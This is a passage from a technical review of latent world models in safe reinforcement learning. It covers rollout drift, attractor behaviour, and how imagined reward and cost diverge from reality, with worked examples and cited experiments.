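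A more serious weakness is the assumption that $\varepsilon$ bounds the one-step error. Song and Cai assume this for every latent state and action, while *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) assumes it only for the region the rollout covers. Training guarantees neither, since it reduces the error only on states from the replay buffer. Hansen and Wang found that hallucinations in their Dreamer 4-style model were concentrated where data were sparse, especially around the edges of what the agent had visited. If the one-step error were 0.01 near the data but 0.5 some distance away, the figures in the table would mean very little.

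In the derivation above, the new error is the model's error at the real state $z_k$, and $L$ is a property of the model. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) instead uses the $L$ of the true dynamics and the model's error at the states its rollouts visit, including imagined ones. The first bound fails when the real trajectory reaches states that the data do not cover, and the second fails when the imagined trajectory does. These possibilities correspond to two conflicting accounts of what happens in latent rollouts.

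### Rollouts that leave the data

The more common account is that the imagined trajectory leaves the states covered by the training data. Hiremath, whose definition of drift builds on this account, adds that value estimates become unreliable away from the data. The GIRL paper assumes this account without testing it. A rollout could also score badly on the paper's KL-based drift metric while visiting only familiar states.

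Wen and colleagues measured how far imagined states drift from experienced ones. They started 48 rollouts from real states and ran each for 40 steps with random actions. By the end, the imagined states were about twice as far from the experienced states as any experienced state was from its neighbours. The unmodified world model's confidence did not change during the rollouts.

Shah and Shrestha's evidence is harder to interpret. They measured the distance between each imagined latent state and the encoding of the true state at that moment, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between two unrelated real states. For a conventionally trained model, the distance reached 0.39 after 3.9 time units and came close to 1 by the end. They describe this as drift far off the posterior distribution. However, a model that produced only familiar but wrong states would also end up near 1, since that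 is the average distance between unrelated familiar states. They also studied a chaotic equation, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, and their main experiment involved no camera images or actions.

A rollout can still be useful after it leaves the region covered by the data. *VPFlow* (2026) trains its model to predict states with the correct value for reaching a goal, without requiring them to match the encoder's output. In a simulated maze, the imagined states left the region of the real trajectories, yet the agent still reached the goal. Dreamer's heads have no comparable training on imagined states, so there is less reason to trust their outputs when a rollout leaves that region.

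### Rollouts that return to familiar states

The return to familiar latent regions that Berger and colleagues observed in RSSM rollouts is the opposite pattern. They call it attractor behaviour.

The agents learned from camera images on four simulated control tasks: Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run. Each task had five training runs of a million environment steps, with different random seeds, using a Gaussian code of 30 numbers, and five more using a categorical code of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The categorical version omitted most of the other changes in DreamerV2 and V3, so it isn't a test of the complete DreamerV3 agent. The rollouts were 50 steps long, about three times as long as those DreamerV3 uses in training.

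Berger and colleagues trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used ensemble disagreement, the spread among their predictions, to measure how familiar a state was. Disagreement should be small where training data are plentiful. From each run, they took the ten states with the least disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the most as unfamiliar starts. They generated closed-loop rollouts from each start and, for comparison, made one-step predictions from latent states they kept correcting with real images.

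The attractor is visible in plots that Berger and colleagues made for the best run on each task. They projected the latent states onto the two directions in which they varied most, and drew arrows for the average movement at each point. In the first RSSM, a rollout from an unfamiliar start soon joined the main flow of arrows. The other three tasks and the categorical code produced similar patterns. They also plotted a non-latent model, an ensemble that predicts body positions and speeds directly, in a similar running task, and its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable.

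Berger and colleagues caution that this analysis is qualitative and should count as "observations rather than definitive findings". A two-dimensional plot of a 230-dimensional state can make a rollout look familiar even when it has departed in one of the other 228 dimensions. The non-latent model also differed from the RSSM in its inputs, architecture and simulated environment, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the instability.

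A second experiment doesn't depend on the projection. Berger and colleagues added a decoder that predicts body positions from the latent state, which barely affected the agents' performance. They then replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator and measured the average absolute position error. The curves average 500 samples at every time step. In closed-loop rollouts, position error accumulated after both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Ensemble disagreement stayed low after familiar starts and quickly fell from high to equally low after unfamiliar ones, so an alarm that relies on disagreement could miss the growing error. When real images kept correcting the state, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and those from unfamiliar starts improved over time.

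This fall in disagreement is consistent with the imagined rollout returning to familiar states while the real body remains in unfamiliar ones. But low disagreement is only indirect evidence of familiarity. Wen and colleagues found that disagreement within a latent ensemble barely rose when they gave a DreamerV3 model random actions, so several networks can make similar predictions for an input that none of them has learned. Some of the fall is also expected because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starting points for their extreme disagreement.

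A one-dimensional example shows how such a pull fits the error recursion. Let $x$ be the distance from familiar states, starting at 1. The real car is skidding, and $x$ grows by 10% per step. The model was trained mostly on cars that recover, so in its rollout $x$ shrinks by 20% per step, and the imagined trajectory looks more ordinary with each one. After 15 steps the real car is at 4.2 and the imagined one at 0.04. Old errors fade because the model has $L = 0.8$, but the gap is still large because the model's one-step error at the real state is $0.3x$, which grows as the real car moves away from familiar states.

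### Reward overestimation in closed-loop imagination

Berger and colleagues also compared the reward the model predicted in each imagined rollout with the reward the simulator gave for the same actions. They plotted the predicted reward minus the simulator's, averaged over 5,000 samples at each time step, so a positive value means the model overestimated the reward. Closed-loop rollouts systematically overestimated reward with both kinds of code, while predictions from states corrected by real images were accurate. The paper shows the bias only as curves and gives no single number for its size.

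Their explanation is that familiar states often coincide with successful behaviour, because more of an agent's stored experience comes from running well as it improves. If a rollout drifts from a stumble back towards familiar states, the imagined body regains its stride and collects reward while the real one falls. The imagined recovery would also remove predicted harm. This explanation is plausible for the tasks they used, which give reward at almost every step. In a task with rare rewards, the most familiar states might be ones where the agent achieves nothing.

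Policy training could also contribute, even without an attractor, because it favours actions with high predicted returns, including those whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose two actions are equally good and the model misjudges each independently by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is too high by 0.5 on average, even though the errors average zero.

The other concerns the comparison itself. The simulator executed actions that the policy had chosen for the imagined body, and a running robot that can't react to its own stumbles will probably lose reward quickly. The experiment shows that the model overestimates the reward of particular action sequences. But the critic is supposed to learn what the policy would earn if it could react to the real body, and the experiment doesn't establish how far the model overestimates that.

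### When each account holds

Both groups agree that the gap between imagination and reality grows, but they disagree about where the imagined states end up relative to the training data. The choice of actions may explain much of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues used random actions, which repeatedly create state-action pairs that the model has never learned. Berger and colleagues used a trained policy that responds to the imagined state. Such a policy tends to choose the action it usually takes in that situation, so the next transition is also likely to be one the model has learned.

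Berger and colleagues' search for unfamiliar states supports this reading. They drew some of these states from open-loop rollouts, where a fixed sequence of actions gradually stops matching the imagined state, and they note that such rollouts are a good source of highly uncertain transitions. Even an RSSM can apparently reach unfamiliar states if its actions don't respond to its current state. Wen and colleagues replaced the true actions in rollouts with random ones and got mixed results. In DreamerV3, two measures of distance from the training data changed by no more than 12%, up or down. In EMERALD, a transformer-based model, the same measures rose by 39% to 158% on three control tasks. Neither study used the same model to compare random actions with a policy that reacts to the imagined state, so the explanation remains an inference.

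If this is right, the type of agent matters. An actor that learns in closed-loop imagination would mostly encounter the pull towards familiar states, at least once its policy has settled. A planner that samples many action sequences, as one variant of SafeDreamer does, would more often push the model into unfamiliar states. The starting states matter too. Dreamer starts its imagined rollouts from encoded real experience, while Berger and colleagues deliberately looked for extreme starts. Their unfamiliar cases are probably more like an emergency than an ordinary training batch.

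A single prediction can also show both kinds of error. Alrasheed and colleagues split the error of a predicted latent state into a part that points away from the set of reachable states and a part that runs along it, toward a different but valid state. Their correction method can remove only the first part. It improved nearly every one-step prediction in two navigation environments, but reduced the average error by 6.4% in one and 3.0% in the other. They attribute the small gains to error along the set. However, an imperfect correction would also give small gains, and their model was not an RSSM, so the proportions of the two kinds of error are uncertain.

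### What could cause the pull

No study has established the cause of attractor behaviour. The RSSM belongs to the family of variational autoencoders, which learn a compressed code by combining reconstruction with a KL penalty. Berger and colleagues suspect that the built-in tendencies of these models cause the behaviour, but they did not test this and leave a formal description of the mechanism to future work.

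Bounded recurrent units are another candidate, though this is conjecture. Dreamer's memory uses a gated recurrent unit, whose update has the form

$$h_t = (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tanh(\cdot),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element and every entry of $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Each new memory value is thus a weighted average of the old value and a number between −1 and 1. A memory that starts in this range can never leave it. A model that predicts changes in position and speed has no such limit, and its errors can grow until the predicted body is moving at an absurd speed.

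This could explain why RSSM rollouts don't blow up, but a bounded state can still be unlike any in the training data. A memory of 200 numbers between −1 and 1 can take an enormous range of values, and the training data occupy a tiny part of that range. Something else would have to guide the rollout towards that part.

Discrete codes could help keep a rollout near the data by removing small errors. If the prior gives the correct value of a variable a probability of 0.98, the sampled value is usually exactly right, and no small deviation carries over to the next step. A continuous code would normally carry some of the error forward. However, Berger and colleagues found similar behaviour with Gaussian codes, so discreteness can't be necessary for the pull toward the data. It isn't sufficient either, since the models that Wen and colleagues studied had categorical codes and their rollouts still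 left the data. With 32 variables of 32 values each, there are about $10^{48}$ possible codes, and a code can combine familiar values in a way that never occurred in the data.

Li and colleagues came closer to an experiment on the pull by controlling how strongly the memory contracts. Their agent's memory consists of pairs of numbers that the model rotates and rescales at each step. Apart from the effects of actions and new codes, a pair fades if its scaling factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Li and colleagues trained six versions with different upper limits on this factor and had each predict 64 steps of a simulated drone flight through obstacles. The inputs were position, velocity and laser distance measurements instead of images.

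The most contractive version, with a largest factor of 0.849, had the lowest error in latent space, at 0.0140, but less contractive versions predicted every observable quantity better. The version with a largest factor of 0.881 best predicted velocity and laser distances, and the version with 0.943 best predicted reward and the drone's position relative to its goal. When the largest factor rose from 0.943 to 1.026, the latent error rose from 0.0518 to 2.2675.

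Li and colleagues conclude that strong contraction can make latent trajectories look alike while discarding information needed for prediction. With a contraction factor of 0.849, at most 9% of the memory's initial content remains after 15 steps unless the other inputs renew it, compared with 41% at 0.943. An imagined drone could lose track of an obstacle this way and still have a low latent error. The experiment shows that contraction can hide a loss of accuracy, but it didn't test whether the rollouts moved towards the training data. The error bars cover different evaluation batches, not repeated training runs.

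Hansen and Wang's results suggest that the cause may not be specific to recurrent networks. Their model uses a transformer instead of an RSSM, yet its perceptual hallucinations turned unfamiliar mazes into familiar ones, and its action-marginalised hallucinations settled into a typical future. The two effects may have different origins, but both would arise if a network with little data about a situation predicts whatever was common in training. Researchers could measure how much the architecture contributes by training two RSSMs that differ only in their recurrent unit and starting both from the same unfamiliar states.

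## How a rollout comes to predict safety that is not there

Before Dreamer existed, researchers had seen an agent exploit its model's errors. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on the Take Cover scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

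The training data came from 10,000 games played with random actions. An encoder compressed each frame to a code of 64 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict the next code and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained the controller, a linear map with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this network's predictions, searching for the parameters that kept the agent alive longest there.

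In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. It could also make a fireball vanish by moving as the fireball began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the network's entire memory as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. A Dreamer actor receives the memory $h_t$ in the same way.

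*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as optimising against the quirks of a neural network. Current robot policies face the same problem. *WoVR* (2026), which trains policies that turn images and instructions into robot actions, describes long rollouts that end in a success the real robot would not achieve. A policy trained naively on these rollouts pursues the imagined success instead of the task. *HaWMPO* (2026) also warns about policies that exploit the biases of their world model.

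### What the temperature changed

Ha and Schmidhuber's network outputs a mixture of Gaussian distributions over the next code. Different components can represent different events, such as a monster firing or holding still. A temperature $\tau$ controls how randomly the model samples from this mixture. The usual method raises each component's weight to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If firing has a weight of 10% at $\tau = 1$, its weight is about 13% at $\tau = 1.15$, 1.2% at 0.5, and less than one in a billion at 0.1.

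Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survives almost to the time limit in the dream but does slightly worse in the game than a random policy. The imagined monsters never shoot at this temperature, whatever the agent does, because the model cannot switch to the mixture component in which fireballs form. The agent therefore doesn't need to find an exploit to survive in the dream.

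Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back. It also makes exploits less reliable, since a movement that extinguishes a fireball under one random draw may fail under the next. But it doesn't make the model more accurate. The model still gets the number of monsters wrong, and an event it has barely learned stays rare. At $\tau = 1.15$, a component's weight of one in a billion rises only to about one in 67 million.

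The dream score can't be used to choose the temperature either. It falls steadily as the temperature rises from 0.10 to 1.30, so choosing the temperature with the highest dream score would select the agent that does worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real scores to find that 1.15 was best. Collecting those scores in a video game harms no one, but with a robot that could injure someone, each trial carries the risk that training in imagination was supposed to avoid.

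### What the inference needs

A safe agent that trains in imagination relies on an inference: the policy's imagined cost is within budget, so its real cost will be too. For this to hold:

1. The latent state must contain the hazard.
2. The dynamics must carry the hazard forward through the rollout.
3. The cost head must recognise the harm in the imagined states.
4. Optimisation must not seek out the exceptions to the other three.

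For a rollout to predict the danger of the small wheeled robot hitting the pillar, the latent state has to record the pillar, and the prior has to keep it in place until the robot arrives. The cost head then has to assign a cost to the collision, and the actor must not have learned the one angle of approach at which the imagined pillar disappears.

Hansen and Wang point out that the encoder and the dynamics model are separate learned functions, so each can fail independently, and that later stages amplify early errors. Even a perfect cost head can't account for a pillar that disappeared from the rollout three steps earlier. The maze planner failed at the first requirement because its latent states ignored a movable block.

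Unlike the others, the fourth requirement can fail even when the model is accurate on average. Suppose a shortcut between the pillars earns more reward than the safe route, every plan that takes it ends in a collision, and the model misses 1% of these collisions. If a planner samples 500 such plans, the model will wrongly predict that five of them are safe, on average. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one is above 99%. The planner then executes one of these plans, because it has a higher reward than the safe route and no predicted collision, so the robot collides almost every time.

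The vanishing fireballs are a failure of this kind. One remedy, which Ha and Schmidhuber proposed for harder tasks, is to alternate between training in the dream and collecting new data in the real environment. Dreamer does this throughout training, so its model can learn from an exploit's failure once the agent has tried it there. But if the model failed to predict a collision, the agent has to collide to collect the correcting data. A latent safety filter trained once on a fixed dataset doesn't get this correction.

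### A car that jumps to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a simple example in which the learned dynamics fail to predict a hazard. The agent can only steer a simulated car, and must keep it out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model learned from images of this scene, but none of them showed the car entering the rectangle. When the model predicts the outcome of actions that take the car into the rectangle, the next predicted image shows the car in a safe place elsewhere.

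The imagined next position is wrong. It is familiar to the model but cannot be reached in one step. Seo and colleagues attribute this error to the model's tendency to map unfamiliar situations onto familiar latent states. This tendency resembles the attractor behaviour in RSSM rollouts.

The safety Bellman equation makes this error worse because it takes the maximum over actions. Suppose the car is just outside the rectangle, with a current margin of 0.5. Every action actually leads to failure, with values of −0.4 for left, −0.5 for straight ahead and −0.3 for right, so the correct value of the state is −0.3, ignoring the discount. If the model predicts that driving straight ahead makes the car jump to safety, with a value of 0.6, the state's value becomes 0.5, the current margin, and the filter does not intervene. If it did intervene, its safety policy would drive the car straight into the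 rectangle, because that action has the highest predicted value.

This could also explain why Seo and colleagues warn that such filters may fail to prevent even known failures. Even if the model correctly predicts a crash into the grey circle, an imagined escape through the rectangle would make the approach to the circle look safe. Cao and Bansal describe a related problem in which the model imagines benign outcomes for unsafe actions, so the filter intervenes late in situations where early intervention matters most.

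### Lava that never appears

Wen and colleagues applied the same sequence of actions in a world model and in Crafter, a survival game with a randomly generated landscape where touching lava is fatal. Lava appeared in the game from the second step on, but never in the model's imagined future.

An agent learning from this rollout would have encountered no danger in walking on. It is less clear whether the model was wrong, because Crafter shows the agent only its surroundings and the lava may have been outside the first image. If it was, a single imagined future without lava doesn't prove drift. The example shows what a missing hazard looks like, but not how often the model omits one.

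### How far imagined cost falls short

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, derive an exact formula for the gap. Their agents use an RSSM with a cost head, but they work in teams and receive lists of measurements instead of images. For a policy that starts from the same latent state in reality and in imagination and runs for $H$ steps,

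$$J^C_{\text{real}} - J^C_{\text{img}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left( B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t) \right).$$

$B_c$ is the average amount by which the cost head underestimates the cost of the current step. $B_V$ is the average amount by which the predicted next state makes the remaining cost look too small. Both averages are over the states the real system visits under this policy.

Suppose the robot collides at the second step with probability 0.5, the model gives the collision a probability of 0.2, and the cost head predicts 0.9 for a collision whose true cost is 1. Without discounting, the real expected cost is 0.5 and the imagined cost is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The cost head accounts for 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the gap, and the dynamics account for (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.27.

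A hazard missing from the latent state has no term of its own in the formula but contributes through the other two, for example as real cost that the cost head failed to predict. Optimisation changes which states the policy visits, so biases that were small under the old policy can be large under the new one.

Shmueli and Shperberg compared imagined and real cost in 18 training runs over windows of 14 steps. The model underestimated the cost in 17 of them, and the exception had almost no real cost. In a StarCraft battle where the cost counts lost units, the average shortfall was 33% of the real cost. The cost head's bias was below 1%, while the estimated dynamics bias had the right sign to explain the shortfall. In HalfCheetah, where two agents control a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the shortfall averaged 35% but ranged from 4% to 68% over three runs. The two estimated biases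 together came to only about a tenth of that shortfall. All these figures are approximate because the measurements spread each episode's real cost evenly over its steps.

A designer might try to allow for the gap by setting a lower budget in imagination. According to Shmueli and Shperberg, guaranteeing safety in their 14-step rollouts would require a margin of $13.1\,\epsilon_c + 83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P$, where $\epsilon_c$ bounds the cost head's bias, $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step, and $\epsilon_P$ bounds the average total variation distance between the real and predicted next states. If $\epsilon_P$ exceeds 0.16, the margin is larger than any gap that could occur. Their best estimate of the upper limit of $\epsilon_P$ was 0.73 for a single agent in HalfCheetah, so the guarantee was of no use.

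### The wrong price

The Lagrange multiplier grows when the policy violates the cost budget, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, but an agent that learns in imagination may judge violations by predicted cost. Suppose the budget is 25, the imagined cost is 15 and the real cost is 40. With a multiplier of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the two possible updates are

$$0.5 + 0.01\,(15 - 25) = 0.40 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 + 0.01\,(40 - 25) = 0.65.$$

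If nothing else changes, five updates on imagined cost bring the multiplier to zero. The actor is then no longer penalized for cost, even though the real cost is 15 over budget. Five updates on real cost would instead raise the multiplier to 1.25.

In practice the policy responds to the multiplier. If the imagined cost is always 15/40 of the real cost, updates on imagined cost can settle where the imagined cost is 25 and the real cost is about 67, whereas updates on real cost can settle at a real cost of 25.

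*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot policies in a world model, updates its multiplier from violations in imagined rollouts, as does the SafeDreamer variant with an actor. Shmueli and Shperberg compared updates using imagined cost with updates using measured cost in their own agent. In HalfCheetah, with a budget of 25, the final cost was 87.0 ± 75.0 using imagined cost and 16.6 ± 2.0 using measured cost. In StarCraft, with a budget of zero, the final costs were closer, at 2.49 ± 0.43 using imagined cost and 2.05 ± 0.42 using measured cost.

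These results favour measured cost, but each comes from only three runs. In HalfCheetah with a budget of 5, the average cost was still higher with imagined updates, but two of those three runs met the budget, compared with one of three with measured updates. Part of the difference could also arise because the two inputs are on different scales. The imagined input is a discounted return, while the measured input is the undiscounted cost of a 1,000-step episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over the episode but only 2.5 as a discounted return. Unless the algorithm rescales one of them, the imagined input is too low even if the model is exact.

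The underestimated costs were still useful for training. Shmueli and Shperberg fixed the multiplier at 1, which gives cost and reward equal weight in their agent. The StarCraft cost fell to 1.75, from 5.28 with no multiplier, and the share of battles won rose from 63% to 97%. A model that underestimates every cost by the same proportion still ranks actions correctly.

A multiplier can't correct a cost head that misses one particular danger. Consider three routes and a budget of 4:

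| Route | Reward | Predicted cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Shortcut | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | 0 |

At a multiplier of 0.3, the agent takes the main route, which scores 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 against the shortcut's 8. The main route's real cost is over budget, so updates on real cost raise the multiplier. Above 0.4, the shortcut scores higher, so the agent switches to it and the real cost jumps to 40. The multiplier then rises indefinitely, but it multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the shortcut keeps its score of 8 and the agent never takes the detour. Only a better cost prediction can change this. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem with the same outcome, in which the multiplier grows without limit and the policy stays unsafe.

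### Why the errors lean toward safety

Failures are usually rare in the training data, because the people who collect it try to avoid accidents and a competent agent has few of them. This can make a model more likely to underestimate danger than to overestimate it, even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose a manoeuvre causes a crash once in 200 attempts and the data contain 100 attempts. The probability that none of them ended in a crash is $0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$, and in that case a model that reproduces the observed frequency predicts no crashes. In the remaining 39% of cases, it predicts at least twice the true crash rate.

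The agent's choices then strengthen the bias. If it can choose among many such manoeuvres, it will avoid those whose risk the model overestimates and prefer those that appear to have none. The manoeuvres it performs therefore have a predicted crash rate of zero, but their real rate is still 1 in 200. Rollouts that return to familiar states add to the bias when most of those states are safe. Berger and colleagues measured this kind of optimism for reward but not for cost.

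Rollouts also predict danger that isn't there. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a simulated walker falls over in the imagined future but keeps walking in the actual environment under the same actions. In VizDoom at a temperature of 1.15, the agent survived for 918 steps in the dream and 1,092 in the game, and some of the imagined deaths had no visible cause. Cao and Bansal note that prediction errors can make a safety filter too cautious as well as overconfident. If failures made up most of the training data, a model that fills gaps with familiar outcomes would probably predict too much danger.

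False danger mainly reduces performance, for instance when a robot avoids a safe corridor. It can also last longer than false safety in an agent that keeps learning from its own experience. An agent that avoids the corridor never collects the data that would correct its model, but if it wrongly considers a hazard safe, it will sooner or later have a real accident to learn from.

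## Hazards that the latent state does not record

A latent state can lack a hazard such as a pillar because the encoder dropped it from the camera image or because the camera never captured it. A better encoder could fix the first problem.

### What it costs to record a small obstacle

The KL penalty rises with every bit of information the model takes from the current image, so recording an obstacle lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction losses by more than it raises the penalty.

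Suppose a pillar covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 colour image, differs from the floor by 0.5 in each of the three colour channels, and is equally likely to be anywhere. If the decoder outputs the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian, its loss is half the squared error plus a constant. Recording the pillar therefore saves

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (4 \times 4 \times 3) \times 0.5^2 = 6 \text{ nats}.$$

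A 4 by 4 square fits into the image in 61 × 61 = 3,721 places. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over them, a posterior that identifies the correct one has a divergence from the prior of $\ln 3721 \approx 8.2$ nats. With equal weights on the two losses, the model's total loss is 2.2 nats lower if it draws bare floor in place of the pillar.

Storing the pillar's rough position doesn't help. Narrowing it down to a 4 by 4 block of neighbouring places takes 5.4 nats, but the decoder's best output is then a faint blur, which lowers the reconstruction loss by only 2.8 nats.

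The result changes if the pillar stays still. The memory can carry its position forward, so the prior predicts it with no further penalty, while the decoder's loss falls by another 6 nats in every frame. After two frames the total reduction is 12 nats, which exceeds the 8.2-nat penalty for recording the pillar. In this idealised model, a pillar that appears for one frame is not worth recording, but one that stays in view for several frames is. An object that jumps to a random place in every frame is never worth recording.

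A rare hazard takes more nats to record. If only one frame in a hundred contains a pillar and nothing signals it in advance, the model needs another $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats to record that the pillar is there. The total is then 12.8 nats, which takes three frames to offset.

### How Dreamer's weights change the balance

The KL term that trains DreamerV3's encoder has a weight of only 0.1, so recording the pillar's position adds about 0.8 nats to the encoder's loss and removes 6. The pillar is therefore worth recording even in a single frame. An obstacle of 2 by 2 pixels is also worth recording, since doing so removes 1.5 nats, but a single pixel is not, since recording it removes less than 0.4.

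DreamerV3's free bits technique, which leaves 1 nat unpenalised for the whole code at each time step, makes less difference. Everything new in the frame has to share that nat, which is enough to distinguish fewer than three equally likely alternatives.

By this calculation, a DreamerV3 encoder should keep most small hazards. But the calculation ignores the network's limited capacity, for which the pillar competes with the rest of the image. A slight error in the brightness of the whole frame adds more to the loss than a missing pillar, so getting the floor right reduces the loss more. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) write that the reconstruction gradient scales with pixel area instead of relevance to the dynamics. The calculation also covers only the encoding step, and the prior may still lose the pillar once the images stop.

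### Evidence on small objects

In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) warned that compact discrete codes may drop details such as a distant pedestrian or a traffic light. Their agent, DIAMOND, predicts the next image directly with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in several passes. They compared its imagined frames with those of IRIS, a 2023 agent that compresses images into discrete tokens, after training both models on the same sets of 100,000 frames. In IRIS's imagined version of the Atari game Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy, and into a reward again in consecutive frames. These errors affected only a few pixels, but they matter because the agent has to avoid enemies and collect rewards.

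DIAMOND outscored both IRIS and DreamerV3 on Asterix, Breakout and Road Runner, where small details matter. On Asterix it scored 3,699, compared with 854 for IRIS and 932 for DreamerV3. But on Bank Heist it scored 20, and DreamerV3 scored 649. Alonso and colleagues attribute DIAMOND's gains over IRIS to its world model, since the two agents learn their behaviour in similar ways. They didn't examine DreamerV3's imagined frames, so its scores are only indirect evidence about what its latent state leaves out.

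*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) later deliberately shrank the important objects in five simulated control tasks, some to just a few pixels. In one task, the ball the agent must catch was a twelfth of its usual size. The paper's agent keeps DreamerV3's RSSM but has no decoder. Training matches the latent state to the encoder's image features and penalizes different features for carrying the same information. The agent clearly outperformed DreamerV3 on the five tasks and performed about as well on 20 standard ones. This suggests that pixel reconstruction is a poor way to train a latent state to record tiny objects, although task scores depend on the whole agent.

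Zhang and colleagues placed one large and one small shape on a video background, and changed the background and both positions at every step. They then trained probes, small networks that predict a property of the scene from the latent state. With DreamerV3, the probe identified the small shape correctly only 40% of the time right after encoding, when guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy fell to chance during 15 steps of imagination.

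DreamerV3's latent state recorded where both objects were, even though the positions were random and useless for prediction. This is consistent with the small penalty that training places on the information the encoder stores. Encoding an object's position removes most of its pixel error, while encoding which small shape it is removes much less. A robot with such a latent state might record that something is on the floor but not whether it is a pillar or a harmless mark.

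Zhang and colleagues propose STARWM, which learns which parts of the image respond to the agent's actions or are predictable over time. Its latent state has to reconstruct mainly those parts, and a separate network handles the rest. With this model, the probe identified the small shape 99% of the time after encoding and 92% after 15 imagined steps.

But STARWM can miss objects that don't respond to the robot's actions, such as a pillar. In a simulated reaching task with a fixed target and a continuous video background, it scored 391, while DreamerV3 scored 881. When Zhang and colleagues also used reward prediction to select the important regions, the score rose to 789. Selecting such an object requires some signal that it matters, and for a hazard the obvious candidate is the cost signal.

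### What a cost head adds when violations are rare

A cost head gives the model a reason to record a hazard however few pixels it covers. The most that this can save is the uncertainty in the cost signal. If one step in a thousand brings a collision, that uncertainty averages

$$0.001 \ln 1000 + 0.999 \ln \tfrac{1000}{999} \approx 0.008 \text{ nats}$$

per step. If the pillar is visible in one frame in ten, recording it saves the decoder 0.6 nats per step on average, about 75 times as much.

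A head that always predicts the average collision rate incurs a large loss, 6.9 nats, on each of the few steps that contain a collision. However, the head trains on latent states that include the current image, so it can learn what contact looks like without the model having to retain the pillar's position from 15 steps earlier.

Even frequent violations may not be enough. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, where the planner's latent states left out a visible block, 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazardous. They added a predictor of the safety label to the world model's training, and separately trained a second encoder on the safety labels alone. A small classifier on each latent state then served as the filter, with its threshold set so that it accepted about 2% of all hazardous actions:

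| Latent state used by the filter | Scene pairs judged correctly | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model with safety labels added | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The small effect of the added labels is uncertain because it comes from one training run. A Dreamer-style model might also respond differently, because this world model learns by predicting its next latent state instead of reconstructing images.

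Results with an RSSM support the same conclusion. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes models that merge futures that look alike but end differently. For example, a push may move or miss an object hidden behind a screen, and the visible image is the same either way. In a task of this kind, an RSSM trained mainly on reconstruction succeeded in 47.8% of episodes, and adding reward and value prediction raised this to 55.6%. Zhou and Zhang's method, which explicitly trains the model to distinguish such futures, reached 74.6%, but its training labels came from the simulator's hidden state.

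### Hazards that the images do not show

In a study first posted in October 2025 and since revised, Kim and colleagues examined hazards that a colour camera cannot show when the agent needs to act. They distinguish an estimation gap, where observations do not reveal a current violation, from a prediction gap, where a violation is visible once it happens but can't be reliably foreseen from the available observations. They produced both gaps with a real robot arm.

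To test the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and keep the wax from exceeding 72 °C. They recorded 180 trajectories with a colour camera and an infrared camera. They trained one DreamerV3-style model on the colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, and built a latent safety filter on each. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. The filter with infrared did this in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter failed to lift the pan and prevent burning in 17 of its 20 trials.

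The colour-only filter often intervened early enough, but its safety policy then left the pan where it was. In one of its rollouts, the model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a safety violation. If the model predicts overheating either way, its predictions don't favour lifting the pan.

In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but colour images show the burns only after it has left. The colour-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the region. This avoided any image of a burnt vehicle, but the vehicle kept getting hotter. With infrared images, the filter drove it out in time.

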